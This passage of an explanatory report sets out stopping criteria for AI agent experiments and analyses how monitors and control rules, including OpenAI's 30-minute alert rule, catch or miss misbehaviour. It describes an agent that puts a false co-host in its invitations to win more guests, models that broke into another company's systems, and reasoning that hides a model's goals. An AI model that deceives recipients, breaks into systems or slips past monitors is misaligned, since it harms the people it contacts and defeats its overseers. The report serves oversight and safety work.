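For agents, the moment just before a permanent step therefore matters most. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) discusses when an agent should hand a decision over to a person. Doing so is most useful before a permanent action and may become less useful as side effects build up. An agent that continues a little longer may find out whether it needs help, but it may also take the permanent step in the meantime. This is another reason for the prior approval that Shavit and colleagues recommend.

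The line between reversible and irreversible is also sharper in the models than in the world. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forward. A blog post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, suggests treating reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could reverse them if they tried. On that view the false invitation is partly reversible, because most guests will forget it within a month, though the university may remember it longer.

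According to the same post, waiting also often reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes means missing the right moment altogether. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) formally compares the expected gain from choosing after the next piece of news, instead of before it, with the loss from acting later. In the worked example, waiting for certain knowledge is worth 8.5 if the delay causes no loss. If the benefit of a harmless run drops from 10 to 4 in the meantime because the speakers' diaries have filled up, waiting is worth only 3.4, slightly less than the 3.5 from running now with safeguards.

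Expecting to learn more doesn't always favour a cautious start. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that it does when the choice is all or nothing, because better information can only raise the value of keeping a decision open and adds nothing to the value of one that nobody can revise. Starting a run that nobody could stop would be such a choice.

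But groups also decide how much to commit, such as how many accounts to give an agent, and the prospect of better information can justify committing either less or more. Applying Epstein's condition means working out what a small extra commitment would be worth after each piece of news that might arrive later, then averaging those values. People should commit less at the start if better information lowers that average, and more if it raises it.

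Epstein's example of people saving money shows how expecting to learn more can lead them to keep less in reserve. People who expect good information about future investments have a reason to save more now so they can use it. But they also have less reason to worry about the future, so they can afford to spend more today. In Epstein's model, the second effect is stronger for people who strongly dislike risk, so they save less. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found something similar for a product that may turn out to be toxic. Expected scientific progress justifies cutting its use early only if people's prudence (roughly, how strongly uncertainty makes them hold back for later) is more than twice their aversion to risk.

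More learning doesn't always mean starting smaller, but the exceptions probably shouldn't worry anyone planning an experiment very much. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) show in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that some published conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a cautious start to be right, so caution can be right even where those conditions fail. They consider the true exceptions somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice.

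In the worked example, the group doesn't go ahead with the run without safeguards, so it causes no harm. With safeguards it goes ahead and accepts an average harm of 3, which is sensible because the benefits are larger. People would be careless if they relied on the undo and stopped checking their instructions, so that the chance of harm rose above 15%. With the safeguards in the example, the run stops being worthwhile once that chance reaches about 27%. These models can't show whether an easy undo actually makes people careless, because the odds in them don't depend on how careful anyone is.

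### Reversible runs and realistic ones

The most awkward objection for agent experiments is that researchers may draw the wrong conclusions from a fully reversible run. The lecture group could let its agent write emails but deliver them only to a folder, then undo everything by deleting the folder. But no guest would reply, complain or ask a difficult question, and the agent might behave differently if it recognised the set-up as a mock-up.

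Fisher and Hanemann call it dependent learning when people can get the information only by taking the action. An oil company unsure whether there is oil off the California coast has to drill to find out. In such cases the usual conclusion changes, because the need to learn becomes a reason to act, at least a little. Fisher and Hanemann would then ask whether acting is the only way to learn, and how much action is enough.

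For the lecture agent, the answer depends on the harm. The false co-host would have shown up in the drafts, so the group could have found it without writing to any guests. How the agent treats an angry guest is harder to learn from drafts.

A group can fill some of that gap with simulated counterparts. It could set up thirty mailboxes of its own and have colleagues, or another AI model, play the guests. The agent then sends real messages and gets real answers, and the group can delete everything afterwards. But simulated guests do only what their designers thought of, so they are good for testing a known worry but much less likely to produce the surprises that make agent experiments worth running.

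Staged exposure is closer to the oil company's exploratory wells. Suppose the group in the worked example, without any of its safeguards, first tries a tenth of the run. This pilot gains 1 if the run is harmless and loses 10 if it is harmful, and it always reveals which type of run it is. On average the pilot loses 0.65. The group then completes the run only if it is harmless, which adds an average of 0.85 × 9 = 7.65, for a total of 7, compared with −6.5 for doing the whole run at once.

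Pilots aren't always so informative. An agent that behaves well with three guests and badly with three hundred would pass the pilot every time. If the pilot reveals only some of the harmful runs, and the rest cause the full loss of 100, it has to reveal nearly half of them for the plan to break even.

The pilot's results also have to be able to change the plan. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, notes that a series of steps counts as an option only if the later decision is still open and the possible loss is limited. If the group has already promised its funders the full run, the pilot only delays any harm the full run would cause.

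Limited real access keeps the consequences genuine but small. The group might give the agent a payment card with 20 dollars on it and let it write only to people who have agreed to hear from it, like the volunteers in *Agents of Chaos*. OpenAI's limited internal use of a long-running model is an example from a large company. This type of run shows how an agent deals with real people and real money, which a run that only saves drafts to a folder cannot show. It doesn't show what the agent would do with 20,000 dollars. To find out, the group has to raise the limit in steps and decide at each step whether the answer is worth the larger possible loss.

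## How stopping criteria are set before an experiment

A group that raises an agent's limits in steps has to decide when to go back a step or end the run. "Stop if the agent misbehaves" is too vague, because two people can read the same messages from the agent and disagree about whether it misbehaved.

### The parts of a criterion

A usable criterion settles

- what to observe, such as money spent or the wording of outgoing email;
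- the threshold that counts as trouble;
- the time window, both for counting and for reacting;
- who decides, which may be a person or a piece of software;
- what to shut off;
- whom to tell;
- the restart condition, meaning what somebody must show before the run may resume.

Detecting when a stopping criterion has been met is often the hard part. TechTarget, a trade publication, points out that a rule against leaking data works only if some tool inspects what leaves the system. The lecture group might write "stop if the agent makes a false claim", but software can't check that reliably. They would catch more false claims with a rule that is easier to apply, such as "the person on duty reads each day's messages and stops the run at the first claim she can't confirm".

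TechTarget also advises against using the same response for every fault. A small overspend may call for a pause, while an agent that is copying private data should lose all its access immediately. The choice of response affects where to set the threshold. If stopping delays the work by an hour, the group can act on weak evidence, but if it destroys two weeks of work, people will want to be sure first, and by then it may be too late to prevent harm.

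The restart condition is easy to leave out. Without one, the decision to resume tends to fall to whoever most wants the results.

### Criteria for the lecture experiment

Suppose the lecture group prepares two responses, a pause and a full stop. In a pause, the group halts the harness, freezes the rented machine with every program on it, and holds outgoing mail. This destroys nothing, and software can do it without waiting for anyone. In a full stop, the group also changes the mailbox password, cancels the payment card, copies the disk and switches the machine off. One member is on duty from nine to six, and the mail server holds all messages outside those hours. The numbers below are guesses for an experiment of this size.

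| What to observe | Threshold and window | Who decides | Response | Whom to tell | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily spending | 60 dollars in 24 hours | Software | Pause | Duty member | Duty member has accepted every purchase |
| New email recipients | A sixth in 24 hours | Software | Pause | Duty member | Duty member has read every message sent |
| Programs the agent leaves running | One; scan every 10 minutes | Software | Pause | Duty member | Duty member has removed or approved the program |
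| Logins or connections outside the permitted list | One, at any time | Software | Full stop | Whole group and the owner of the other system | An outsider has reviewed the logs, and the group has rebuilt the machine |
| Logs and monitors | No signal for 5 minutes | Software | Pause | Duty member | Duty member has repaired and tested them |
| Complaints from recipients | One; react within an hour of reading it | Duty member | Pause | Whole group and the recipient | The group has found the cause and sent a correction |
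| Speakers who have agreed | None by noon on day 7 | Duty member | Full stop | Whole group and invited guests | None; the run is over |
| Anything that makes someone uneasy | No threshold; at once | Anyone in the group, alone | Pause or full stop | Whole group | Two people, one from outside the group, agree in writing |
| Total money and time | 200 dollars, or noon on day 14 | Software | Full stop | Whole group | None; the run is over |

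Under these criteria, the invitation with the false co-host reaches five people instead of thirty, because the cap on recipients pauses the run when the agent tries to write to a sixth. The duty member has to read the five messages before the run can resume, and she finds the false claim when she does.

The reminder program would trigger its own criterion within ten minutes. The row about speakers is there to end a run that is no longer useful, and is unrelated to danger.

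### Why the group should write them first

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who wrote a book about quitting, calls stopping criteria "kill criteria". According to the podcast Coaching for Leaders, she recommends setting them in advance, when the emotions of the moment have less influence, and says the best ones contain both a state and a date. The San Diego Union-Tribune's *Do you know when to quit?* describes them as "unlesses", meaning that you stop unless certain things happen by a certain time. One example is "No speaker has agreed by noon on day 7". A safety criterion often needs no date, because even one login to a stranger's computer is reason to stop whenever it happens.

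Duke also suggests working on the hardest part of a project first. Wharton Global Youth Program's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It’s Time to Quit* reports her example that there is no point in building a pedestal for a juggling monkey before finding out whether the monkey can juggle. For the lecture group, the doubtful part is whether the agent tells strangers the truth, which the group could test on drafts before paying for a web address.

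Research on escalating commitment, the tendency to put more into a course of action because it is going badly, gives some support for deciding early when to stop. Staw started this work with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment in which 240 business students played an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions should get an extra $10 million for research and development, and others read that someone else had chosen. Staw then told half of each group that the chosen division had done well and the other half that it had done badly, and asked everyone to divide another $20 million between the two divisions.

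*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had chosen a division to fund later put 64.8% of the new money into it after bad results and 46.0% after good ones. The difference was smaller for students who hadn't made the first choice.

Later attempts to find the effect have been less successful. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 students, using Staw's figures but changing the decision to one about advertising or product design. On average, their students reinvested 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones. Armstrong and colleagues also object that Staw's students couldn't tell which division would earn more in future, so either choice was defensible, including continuing to invest after bad results.

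Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's own text into Polish and analysed 365 people. Responsibility for the first choice made no measurable difference, and people put more money into whichever division was doing better. Białek and colleagues left out a step that may matter, in which Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. They thought it would confuse the comparison. Researchers who have written a grant proposal are probably closer to Staw's students in this respect.

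FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. The effect may well be real under some conditions, but it is unlikely to be as large as first reported.

If people do escalate their commitment to a failing project, written criteria may not stop them. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that minimum targets reduced escalation when missing a target would lead to a change of policy. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a failing product, and found that rules the executives had set for themselves did little. Committing to a rule supplied to them or bringing in a new person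 to decide helped most, though neither removed the bias completely. Boulding and colleagues think the self-made rules failed because an accurate rule is hard to define in a complex situation. They also found that managers interpreted the data as more favorable to the product than it was.

An agent experiment is also a complex situation, so the lecture group would benefit from having someone who has run agents before review its thresholds, and someone who didn't design the run decide on restarts. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) tested another aid that takes little effort. In three experiments, one using an investment task and two based on poker, people who had planned to stop and deliberate at a critical moment were less likely to stick to a failing course. The group could schedule meetings on days 3, 7 and 10 to ask whether it would start this run today, knowing what it knows now.

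Other reasons for setting criteria early don't depend on psychology. Software can enforce a threshold only if someone has set it. An agent can send several hundred messages while researchers debate whether the first one was acceptable. Readers can also trust a result more if they know that nobody moved the threshold to let an interesting run continue.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose 1 agent run in 200 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 runs, the monitor catches on average 4.75 of the 5 harmful ones and flags 19.9 of the 995 harmless ones. That makes about 25 stops, of which about 5 are justified.

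A team that gets four false alarms for every real one may start to ignore the monitor, which would be a mistake because an alarm raises the chance that the run is harmful from 0.5% to 19%. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the harm would be more than about 4.2 times as bad as interrupting a harmless run, since there are 19.9 false alarms for every 4.75 real ones. In the earlier worked example, the harm was rated at 100 and the value of a harmless run at 10, so the group should stop at every alarm, even if each false alarm meant losing the whole run.

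False stops become more common when the monitor checks the same run repeatedly. If each of 50 independent checks has a 2% false-alarm rate, a harmless run passes all of them with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the monitor stops about 64% of harmless runs. Among 1,000 runs, 5 of them harmful, that would be more than 630 false stops, and the harmful runs would be hard to pick out.

To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole run at 5%, the group would have to lower the rate per check to about 0.1%. It could require stronger evidence before stopping, but the monitor would then miss more harm. It could instead stop only when two monitors agree. If their errors are independent and each has a 2% false-alarm rate, both will raise a false alarm in 0.04% of checks, or in about 2% of runs with 50 checks. But if each catches 95% of harmful actions, both will catch only 90%. Two copies of the same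 model reading the same text will make many of the same errors, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

### Setting thresholds for repeated looks

Statisticians have had methods for checking data repeatedly during an experiment since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test. The test applies to signs that are too minor to justify stopping an experiment on their own but are worrying if they accumulate.

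Suppose the lecture group will tolerate an agent that gets a detail wrong, such as the starting time, in 1% of its emails, but not one that does so in 10%. The group keeps a score that starts at 1. After each email, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 10% error rate, divided by its probability at a 1% error rate. An email with an error multiplies the score by 10 (0.10 divided by 0.01), and an email without one divides it by 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90).

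The group chooses the error rates it can live with: α is the chance of stopping a good agent, and β is the chance of clearing a bad one. Wald's approximate limits are

stop if the score reaches (1 − β) / α

clear the agent if the score falls to β / (1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, the score's upper and lower limits are 19 and 1/19. One slip raises the score to at most 10, which isn't enough to stop the run, but two slips among the first 19 emails are. If the first 31 emails are all clean, the group can clear the agent. The group can check the score after every email without raising the false-alarm rate, because the limits already allow for repeated checks. On average, the test also needs fewer emails than a fixed-size test with the same error rates.

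The agent might still get worse later, so a cautious group would reset the score to 1 and continue. The 5% then applies to each round of the test rather than to the whole two weeks. The method also assumes that each email provides independent evidence. If the agent copies a wrong starting time into thirty invitations, the group should count that as one mistake.

When people can review the data only occasionally, they can use a group-sequential design, which fixes a small number of looks in advance and divides the permitted false-alarm rate among them. Testing at the usual 5% level at each of five evenly spaced looks produces a false alarm about 14% of the time. This rate is lower than five independent tests would give because each look includes the earlier data. Stuart Pocock's version uses a stricter level of about 1.6% at every look, which brings the total back to 5%. Peter O'Brien and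 Thomas Fleming's version is extremely strict at first and relaxes to about 4% at the last look.

The O'Brien–Fleming pattern, which requires stronger evidence to stop at early checks, suits researchers who don't want to announce a success based on little data. A group watching for harm has less reason to be strict early on, since stopping early prevents more of the damage. If the group won't accept an event even once, such as the agent breaking into someone's account, the threshold is one occurrence and requires no statistical calculation.

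### Stopping because something seems wrong

The calculations in the last few pages work only if the group knows what to count. Before the lecture run, nobody had thought of an invented co-host. The rule "If anything feels uncomfortable, shut it down" covers that case and any others the group failed to list, which is the main argument for a stop based on judgement.

Stopping a run whenever a researcher feels uneasy has serious drawbacks. One researcher will stop a run over a slightly pushy email, while another will let a false one pass, so the rule gives different results on different days and runs are hard to compare. The rule also can't stop a run while all the researchers are asleep.

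Researchers can also feel pressure to keep quiet. A junior researcher who sees something odd the evening before a paper is due may decide that her professor must have seen it too. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three experiments with 3,888 people and found that people place more trust in decision makers who stick with a failing course. Those experiments weren't about AI labs, but they suggest that someone who stops an experiment may damage their reputation.

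Some of this can be remedied. Under the rules in the table above, anyone can pause the run alone, and the pause destroys nothing, so a junior member isn't asking for much. In Simonson and Staw's experiments, evaluating people on how they decided rather than on the outcome also reduced escalation. For the lecture group, this would mean thanking someone who had a sensible reason to stop a run, even if the run turned out to be harmless. If the professor seems annoyed by the first false alarm, people probably won't raise another alarm, even about a real problem.

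Hard limits make up for several of the weaknesses of judgement-based stops. They work at night and apply equally to every run, whoever is in charge. They can also force someone to look, as the cap on recipients did. Judgement-based stops, in turn, lead to new hard limits. After the episode with the university, for example, the group can have the harness hold any message that names an organisation outside an approved list, so that the next group to run such an agent doesn't have to rely on someone spotting the same thing.

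### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI adopted a rule that combines automatic detection, human judgement and a deadline. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the rule.

In OpenAI's monitoring system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags the activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert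 is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The rule covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities, and extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run models rather than update their weights), though the figure varies a lot between workloads. At that rate, monitoring a run that uses 1,000 dollars' worth of inference would cost about 200 dollars more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI told a reporter that customers wouldn't be charged for this, but it didn't disclose what share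 of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't work out the total cost.

The default for unresolved alarms matters more than it may seem. Suppose staff can settle half of the 25 alarms from the earlier calculation within 30 minutes, whether real or false. About 12 cases remain open, of which two or three are harmful. Continuing until somebody proves harm lets those harmful runs carry on, while pausing delays about ten harmless ones. Because most alarms are false, people will usually be inclined to continue, and a rule that required them to prove harm before pausing would give them an easy excuse. OpenAI's version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

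The half-hour limit is still only an expectation placed on people, and OpenAI's description doesn't mention an automatic pause when it ends. One of the three teams paged is the research team, which may want the run to continue. OpenAI hasn't published who decides if the teams disagree or what they must show before a restart.

The two half-hours can also add up to a one-hour delay after the monitoring detects a problem. That may be short enough for a training run in a sealed environment, but it would be far too long for an agent with email access, so the lecture group's software pauses before it requests input.

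The rule works only on activity that the monitors catch. Forlini notes that research, including work at Anthropic, has shown that a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of its goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in that reasoning. The monitors can also use the classifiers and the record of tool actions. OpenAI hasn't published the system's catch rates or false-alarm rates, so nobody outside the company can do the arithmetic above for the real rule.

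### What early stops do to the results

Stopping an experiment early loses some data. If the lecture group ends the run on day 4, it won't learn how the agent would have behaved on day 10. By then the agent might have stopped waiting for replies or filled its notes with old mistakes. The group may also never find out whether the alarm was false.

Stops can also distort what the group does measure. Suppose it wants to know how often the agent writes a false email, and it ends each run at the first one. If the true rate is 10%, some runs end after one email and give an estimate of 100%, others end after two and give 50%, and a few go on for thirty or more. The average of these estimates is about 26%, more than twice the true rate. Pooling the runs avoids most of the error, since 100 runs would contain 100 false emails among roughly 1,000, or 10%.

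Leaving out stopped runs altogether causes a worse error in the other direction. With the monitor from the earlier example, 975 of 1,000 runs finish without an alarm, and those runs include an average of 0.25 harmful ones. A paper that reported only completed runs would put the rate of harm at about 1 in 3,900 instead of 1 in 200, and a better monitor would make that estimate even lower.

Survival analysis can use the observed part of a stopped run. Its standard methods assume that stopping a run is unrelated to what would have happened next, which is wrong here because the group stops the runs that look dangerous. The group can recover some of the missing information by continuing the run from a copy of the machine on an isolated network, with colleagues playing the guests. This may show whether the agent was about to send the same false claim to twenty-five more people.

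A report on the experiment should give readers enough to correct for all this. At a minimum they need

- the number of runs the group started, finished and stopped, with the criterion behind each stop;
- the criteria as the group wrote them before the start, and every later change with its date and reason;
- how far each stopped run had got, in actions as well as hours;
- whether the alarm turned out to be real, false or impossible to settle;
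- any effects outside the experiment, and what the group did about them;
- whether a restarted run counts as the same run or a new one.

For twenty lecture runs, a short version might read: "Thirteen runs reached day 14. Software stopped four for exceeding the recipient limit and one for a lost log connection, and two ended because a group member objected to the wording of an email. We judged three of the seven stops justified and couldn't settle one." It would help to add the times when someone considered stopping a run and decided against it. No log records these unless the person writes them down, and they are the best evidence of whether people felt free to use the rule.

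## What earlier experiments in other fields show

Doctors, engineers and stock traders had rules for stopping dangerous work long before AI agents existed. Most of the well-documented cases are disasters, because tests that are stopped in time don't lead to official inquiries. These cases can show how stopping rules fail, and occasionally how one succeeds, but not how often either happens.

### Who may end an experiment on people

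In 1947, American judges in Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners and set out ten conditions for research on people, known as *The Nuremberg Code*. Point 9 lets a subject end the experiment once continuing "seems to him to be impossible". Point 10 requires the scientist in charge to be prepared to end it at any stage if he has probable cause to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject.

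Both stops depend on someone's judgement. The subject can stop without proving anything, while the scientist is supposed to have grounds, which seems fair because the subject bears the risk. Neither stop helps much if the subject can't make himself heard and the scientist no longer notices that something is wrong. By most accounts, this happened in the Stanford prison experiment in August 1971.

The psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a university basement and planned to run it for two weeks. *The Menace Within* (Stanford Magazine, 2011) reports that he and his colleagues picked 24 students from more than 70 volunteers and randomly assigned each to be a guard or a prisoner. A university committee had approved the study. The guards taunted the prisoners, stripped them and woke them after a few hours' sleep. One prisoner, Richard Yacco, recalls asking how he could quit and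 being told he couldn't, because he had agreed to the full experiment.

Philip Zimbardo could have ended the Stanford prison experiment at any time, but he was also playing the prison's superintendent. By the third day he was sleeping in his office, and he later said he had stopped being the researcher. Craig Haney, a graduate student who helped run the study, remembers being shocked when he first saw prisoners with paper bags over their heads, but by the next day he wasn't thinking about it.

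The objection came from Christina Maslach, who had just finished her doctorate and had no part in the study. Zimbardo had arranged for outsiders to interview everyone on Friday, and she came by the evening before. She saw guards march the prisoners to the toilet with their feet chained together and bags over their heads, and told Zimbardo that what he was doing to them was terrible. After a long argument he agreed to stop the study, which had lasted six days.

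Maslach had no formal power to end the experiment. She was dating Zimbardo, and she told Stanford Magazine that she might have left if she hadn't been. She doesn't know what she would have done if he had refused to stop. A research group can't rely on a relationship like that, but it can schedule something like the Friday interviews. For the lecture experiment, someone who has never seen the agent's outbox could read it on days 3, 7 and 10, before the group gets used to what is in it.

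An experiment can continue even when many outsiders are watching it. Maslach (2018), in *Statement by Christina Maslach*, lists academic colleagues, prison experts, family members and staff who brought food among those who saw the Stanford prison experiment in operation. She mentions them to rebut the charge that the experiment was faked, but the list also shows that outside observers may not end an experiment. The group would have to ask its outside reader directly whether the run should continue, and agree beforehand that a "no" pauses it.

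The charge that the Stanford Prison Experiment was faked comes mainly from Thibault Le Texier. The French researcher went through the study's archive, interviewed about half of the participants, and concluded that there was evidence of manipulation, according to Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025). Dave Eshelman, the harshest guard, says he planned his cruelty to give the researchers something to work with. Another guard, John Mark, thinks Zimbardo never meant to run the full two weeks and wanted a dramatic climax and a quick end.

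Mark was guessing at Zimbardo's intentions, but if he is right, Maslach's objection mattered less than the usual story suggests, because Zimbardo would soon have stopped anyway. Zimbardo (2018), in *Philip Zimbardo’s Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment*, maintains that he ended a planned two-week study because guards and prisoners had reacted so badly. Yacco remembers hearing on Thursday, the night of the argument, that the study would end the next day, which fits either version. The main witnesses to the argument are Maslach and Zimbardo themselves, who married in 1972.

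The study is therefore weak evidence about human nature and only moderately good evidence about stopping. Its most useful part for agent experiments is Haney's memory of the paper bags, which is relevant whether or not the guards were acting. People who see the same odd behaviour every day stop finding it odd, so a stopping rule that relies on their discomfort becomes less likely to trigger.

### When nobody can feel that something is wrong

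In a placebo-controlled drug trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the real drug. That makes the comparison fair, but it also keeps doctors from seeing whether the drug is killing people. Large trials therefore often have a data and safety monitoring board, an independent committee that looks at the results for each group while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it.

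Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and these are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppressed the extra beats also saved lives. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had begun treatment. Only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats had been suppressed by a drug went on to the comparison, in which 1,455 of them received encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo.

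Over an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients on the two drugs died of an irregular heartbeat or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of the 725 on placebo. If the drugs had made no difference, a result at least this bad for them would occur by chance in about one in 7,000 trials. Checking the data repeatedly couldn't plausibly explain a result that extreme. The board recommended stopping both drugs, and the trial's organisers did so in April.

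The final count of deaths from all causes, which covered a few more patients, was 63 among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). At the placebo rate, about 37 fewer people on the drugs would have died.

Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of such a death. A doctor treating twenty of them with the drugs would have expected roughly one death or cardiac arrest from an irregular heartbeat in ten months, which would not have seemed suspicious. The patients' heart recordings also looked better than before. The rule "If anything feels uncomfortable, shut it down" would not have helped here, because nobody had a reason to feel uncomfortable until someone compared the two groups.

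An agent can look successful in the same misleading way. Suppose the lecture group judges its agent by how many guests accept. An invitation that falsely names a well-known university as co-host will probably attract more guests than an honest one, so the false claim improves the score. To catch this, the group needs to measure the harm itself, for example by tracking the share of claims in the emails that somebody has confirmed. To detect small differences, it also needs a comparison, perhaps with invitations that a person wrote.

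The organisers stopped only the drugs they had evidence against. According to NHLBI's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the summary by the US heart institute that ran the trial, they changed the protocol and continued with a third drug, moricizine. They stopped that part in August 1991, again because of excess deaths. Continuing was defensible in 1989, when only 272 patients had received moricizine or its placebo, too few to judge the drug. The October guidance on suspending similar agents after a serious incident faces the same difficulty, because when evidence against one agent arrives, there may be hardly any about similar agents.

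The chairman of the trial's steering committee soon made the stop public, presenting the interim figures to the press on 25 April. Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* reported that the two drugs would lose their approval for milder cases. The stop protected a few hundred people in the trial, but the announcement could reach everyone else taking the drugs. A group that stops an agent should likewise tell others who run the same model with the same tools.

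### Leaving time for the harm to show

In March 2006, doctors in London gave the antibody TGN1412 to people for the first time, dosing six healthy volunteers within minutes of each other. A violent immune reaction began in all six about an hour after the infusion, so the doctors had far less time to notice a pattern than the CAST board, which had months. Within 16 hours all six volunteers were critically ill. They survived, but with permanent damage, including amputated fingertips and toes.

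The doctors were free to stop at any moment, but by the time they had a reason to, everyone due to get the drug had already received it. At ten-minute intervals, for example, the sixth volunteer would get the drug 50 minutes after the first, before the first had shown any reaction. An infusion also can't be reversed. The trial therefore belongs in the bottom row of the earlier table of safeguards, where stopping prevents no harm.

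The first official inquiry blamed the drug, not the design of the study. In the BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, accused the British regulator of "covering its back" and said that dosing the volunteers one at a time could have meant fewer serious injuries. His point about dosing seems right even if the inquiry was correct about the drug. Investigators found no fault in its manufacture, so the danger came from the antibody's design, and waiting longer between volunteers protects people from a danger that nobody has predicted.

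An expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended the same precaution on 7 December 2006, according to the Royal Statistical Society's own report after the accident (2007). For trials of this type, the group advised giving the first dose to one person and then waiting long enough for any bad reaction to develop (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). In its 2007 guideline on first trials in humans, the European Medicines Agency asked for an adequate observation period between subjects and a protocol that defines when to stop and who decides.

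The same arithmetic applies to agents. The number of people exposed before the first warning is roughly the time the warning takes divided by the time between exposures. With an hour's delay and ten minutes between doses, that is six. If a misled guest takes a day to complain and the agent sends an email every ten minutes, it is 144. The lecture group could send one invitation and wait for the answer before sending the next, which would be slow but wouldn't require a monitor to recognise a lie. If the group can't wait a day between emails, its cap on new recipients also limits how many people could be misled before the first complaint.

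The TGN1412 trial also shows that good results in a mock-up may not carry over to real use. The researchers calculated the starting dose from one that did no harm in animals, and a subtle difference between monkeys and humans may explain why it harmed the volunteers. Good behavior with simulated guests is roughly equivalent to passing the animal test, so it would still be a mistake to skip a first trial of the agent with a single real guest.

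### A shutdown that probably made things worse

On 26 April 1986, the crew of reactor 4 at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had planned to begin with the reactor producing about 700 megawatts of heat, but its output fell to 30 during the preparations, and they could only bring it back to about 200.

When the test plan at Chernobyl didn't work, the crew changed it. "The operating staff did not stop and think", according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the second report on the disaster by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers. The report says that if a nuclear test's procedure turns out not to work, the test should stop until people have reviewed any change through a process agreed in advance.

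The lecture group's table doesn't list "the set-up no longer matches the plan" as a reason to pause, but it should. If the agent's mailbox stops working on day 2 and someone lends it her own, that won't breach any cap on spending or recipients, but the group will be running a different experiment with more at stake. Delays should also be a reason to pause. The Chernobyl crew had permission to switch off the emergency cooling for their test, but the test was delayed and the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours without it. The IAEA doesn't think this affected the accident, but saw it as a sign that people at the plant took their safeguards lightly.

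To keep the power up, the crew had raised almost all the control rods, which slow the reaction when inserted. The operating rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 rods. According to later calculations cited in World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the reserve was equivalent to eight. The crew probably didn't know this, because the computer that worked out the reserve was about 50 metres from the controls, took 10 to 15 minutes and had become unreliable by then. The automatic protection system didn't use the figure, so it didn't enforce the limit.

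The test began at 01:23:04. At 01:23:40 somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sends all the control rods down into the reactor, and three seconds later alarms signalled a power surge. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the neutron-absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised there was 1.25 metres of water under the graphite. Water absorbs some neutrons, while graphite helps keep the reaction going. As the rods moved down, the graphite pushed the water out, so the shutdown at first made the reaction stronger at the bottom of the reactor.

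It is uncertain whether this destroyed the reactor. The slowing pumps may have let the cooling water boil, which also speeds up the reaction in this type of reactor. A runaway may already have been under way when someone pressed the button. The IAEA considers the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" but adds that it hardly matters whether they caused the accident, since a flaw that could have caused it should not have been there. Staff at another plant had found the flaw in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

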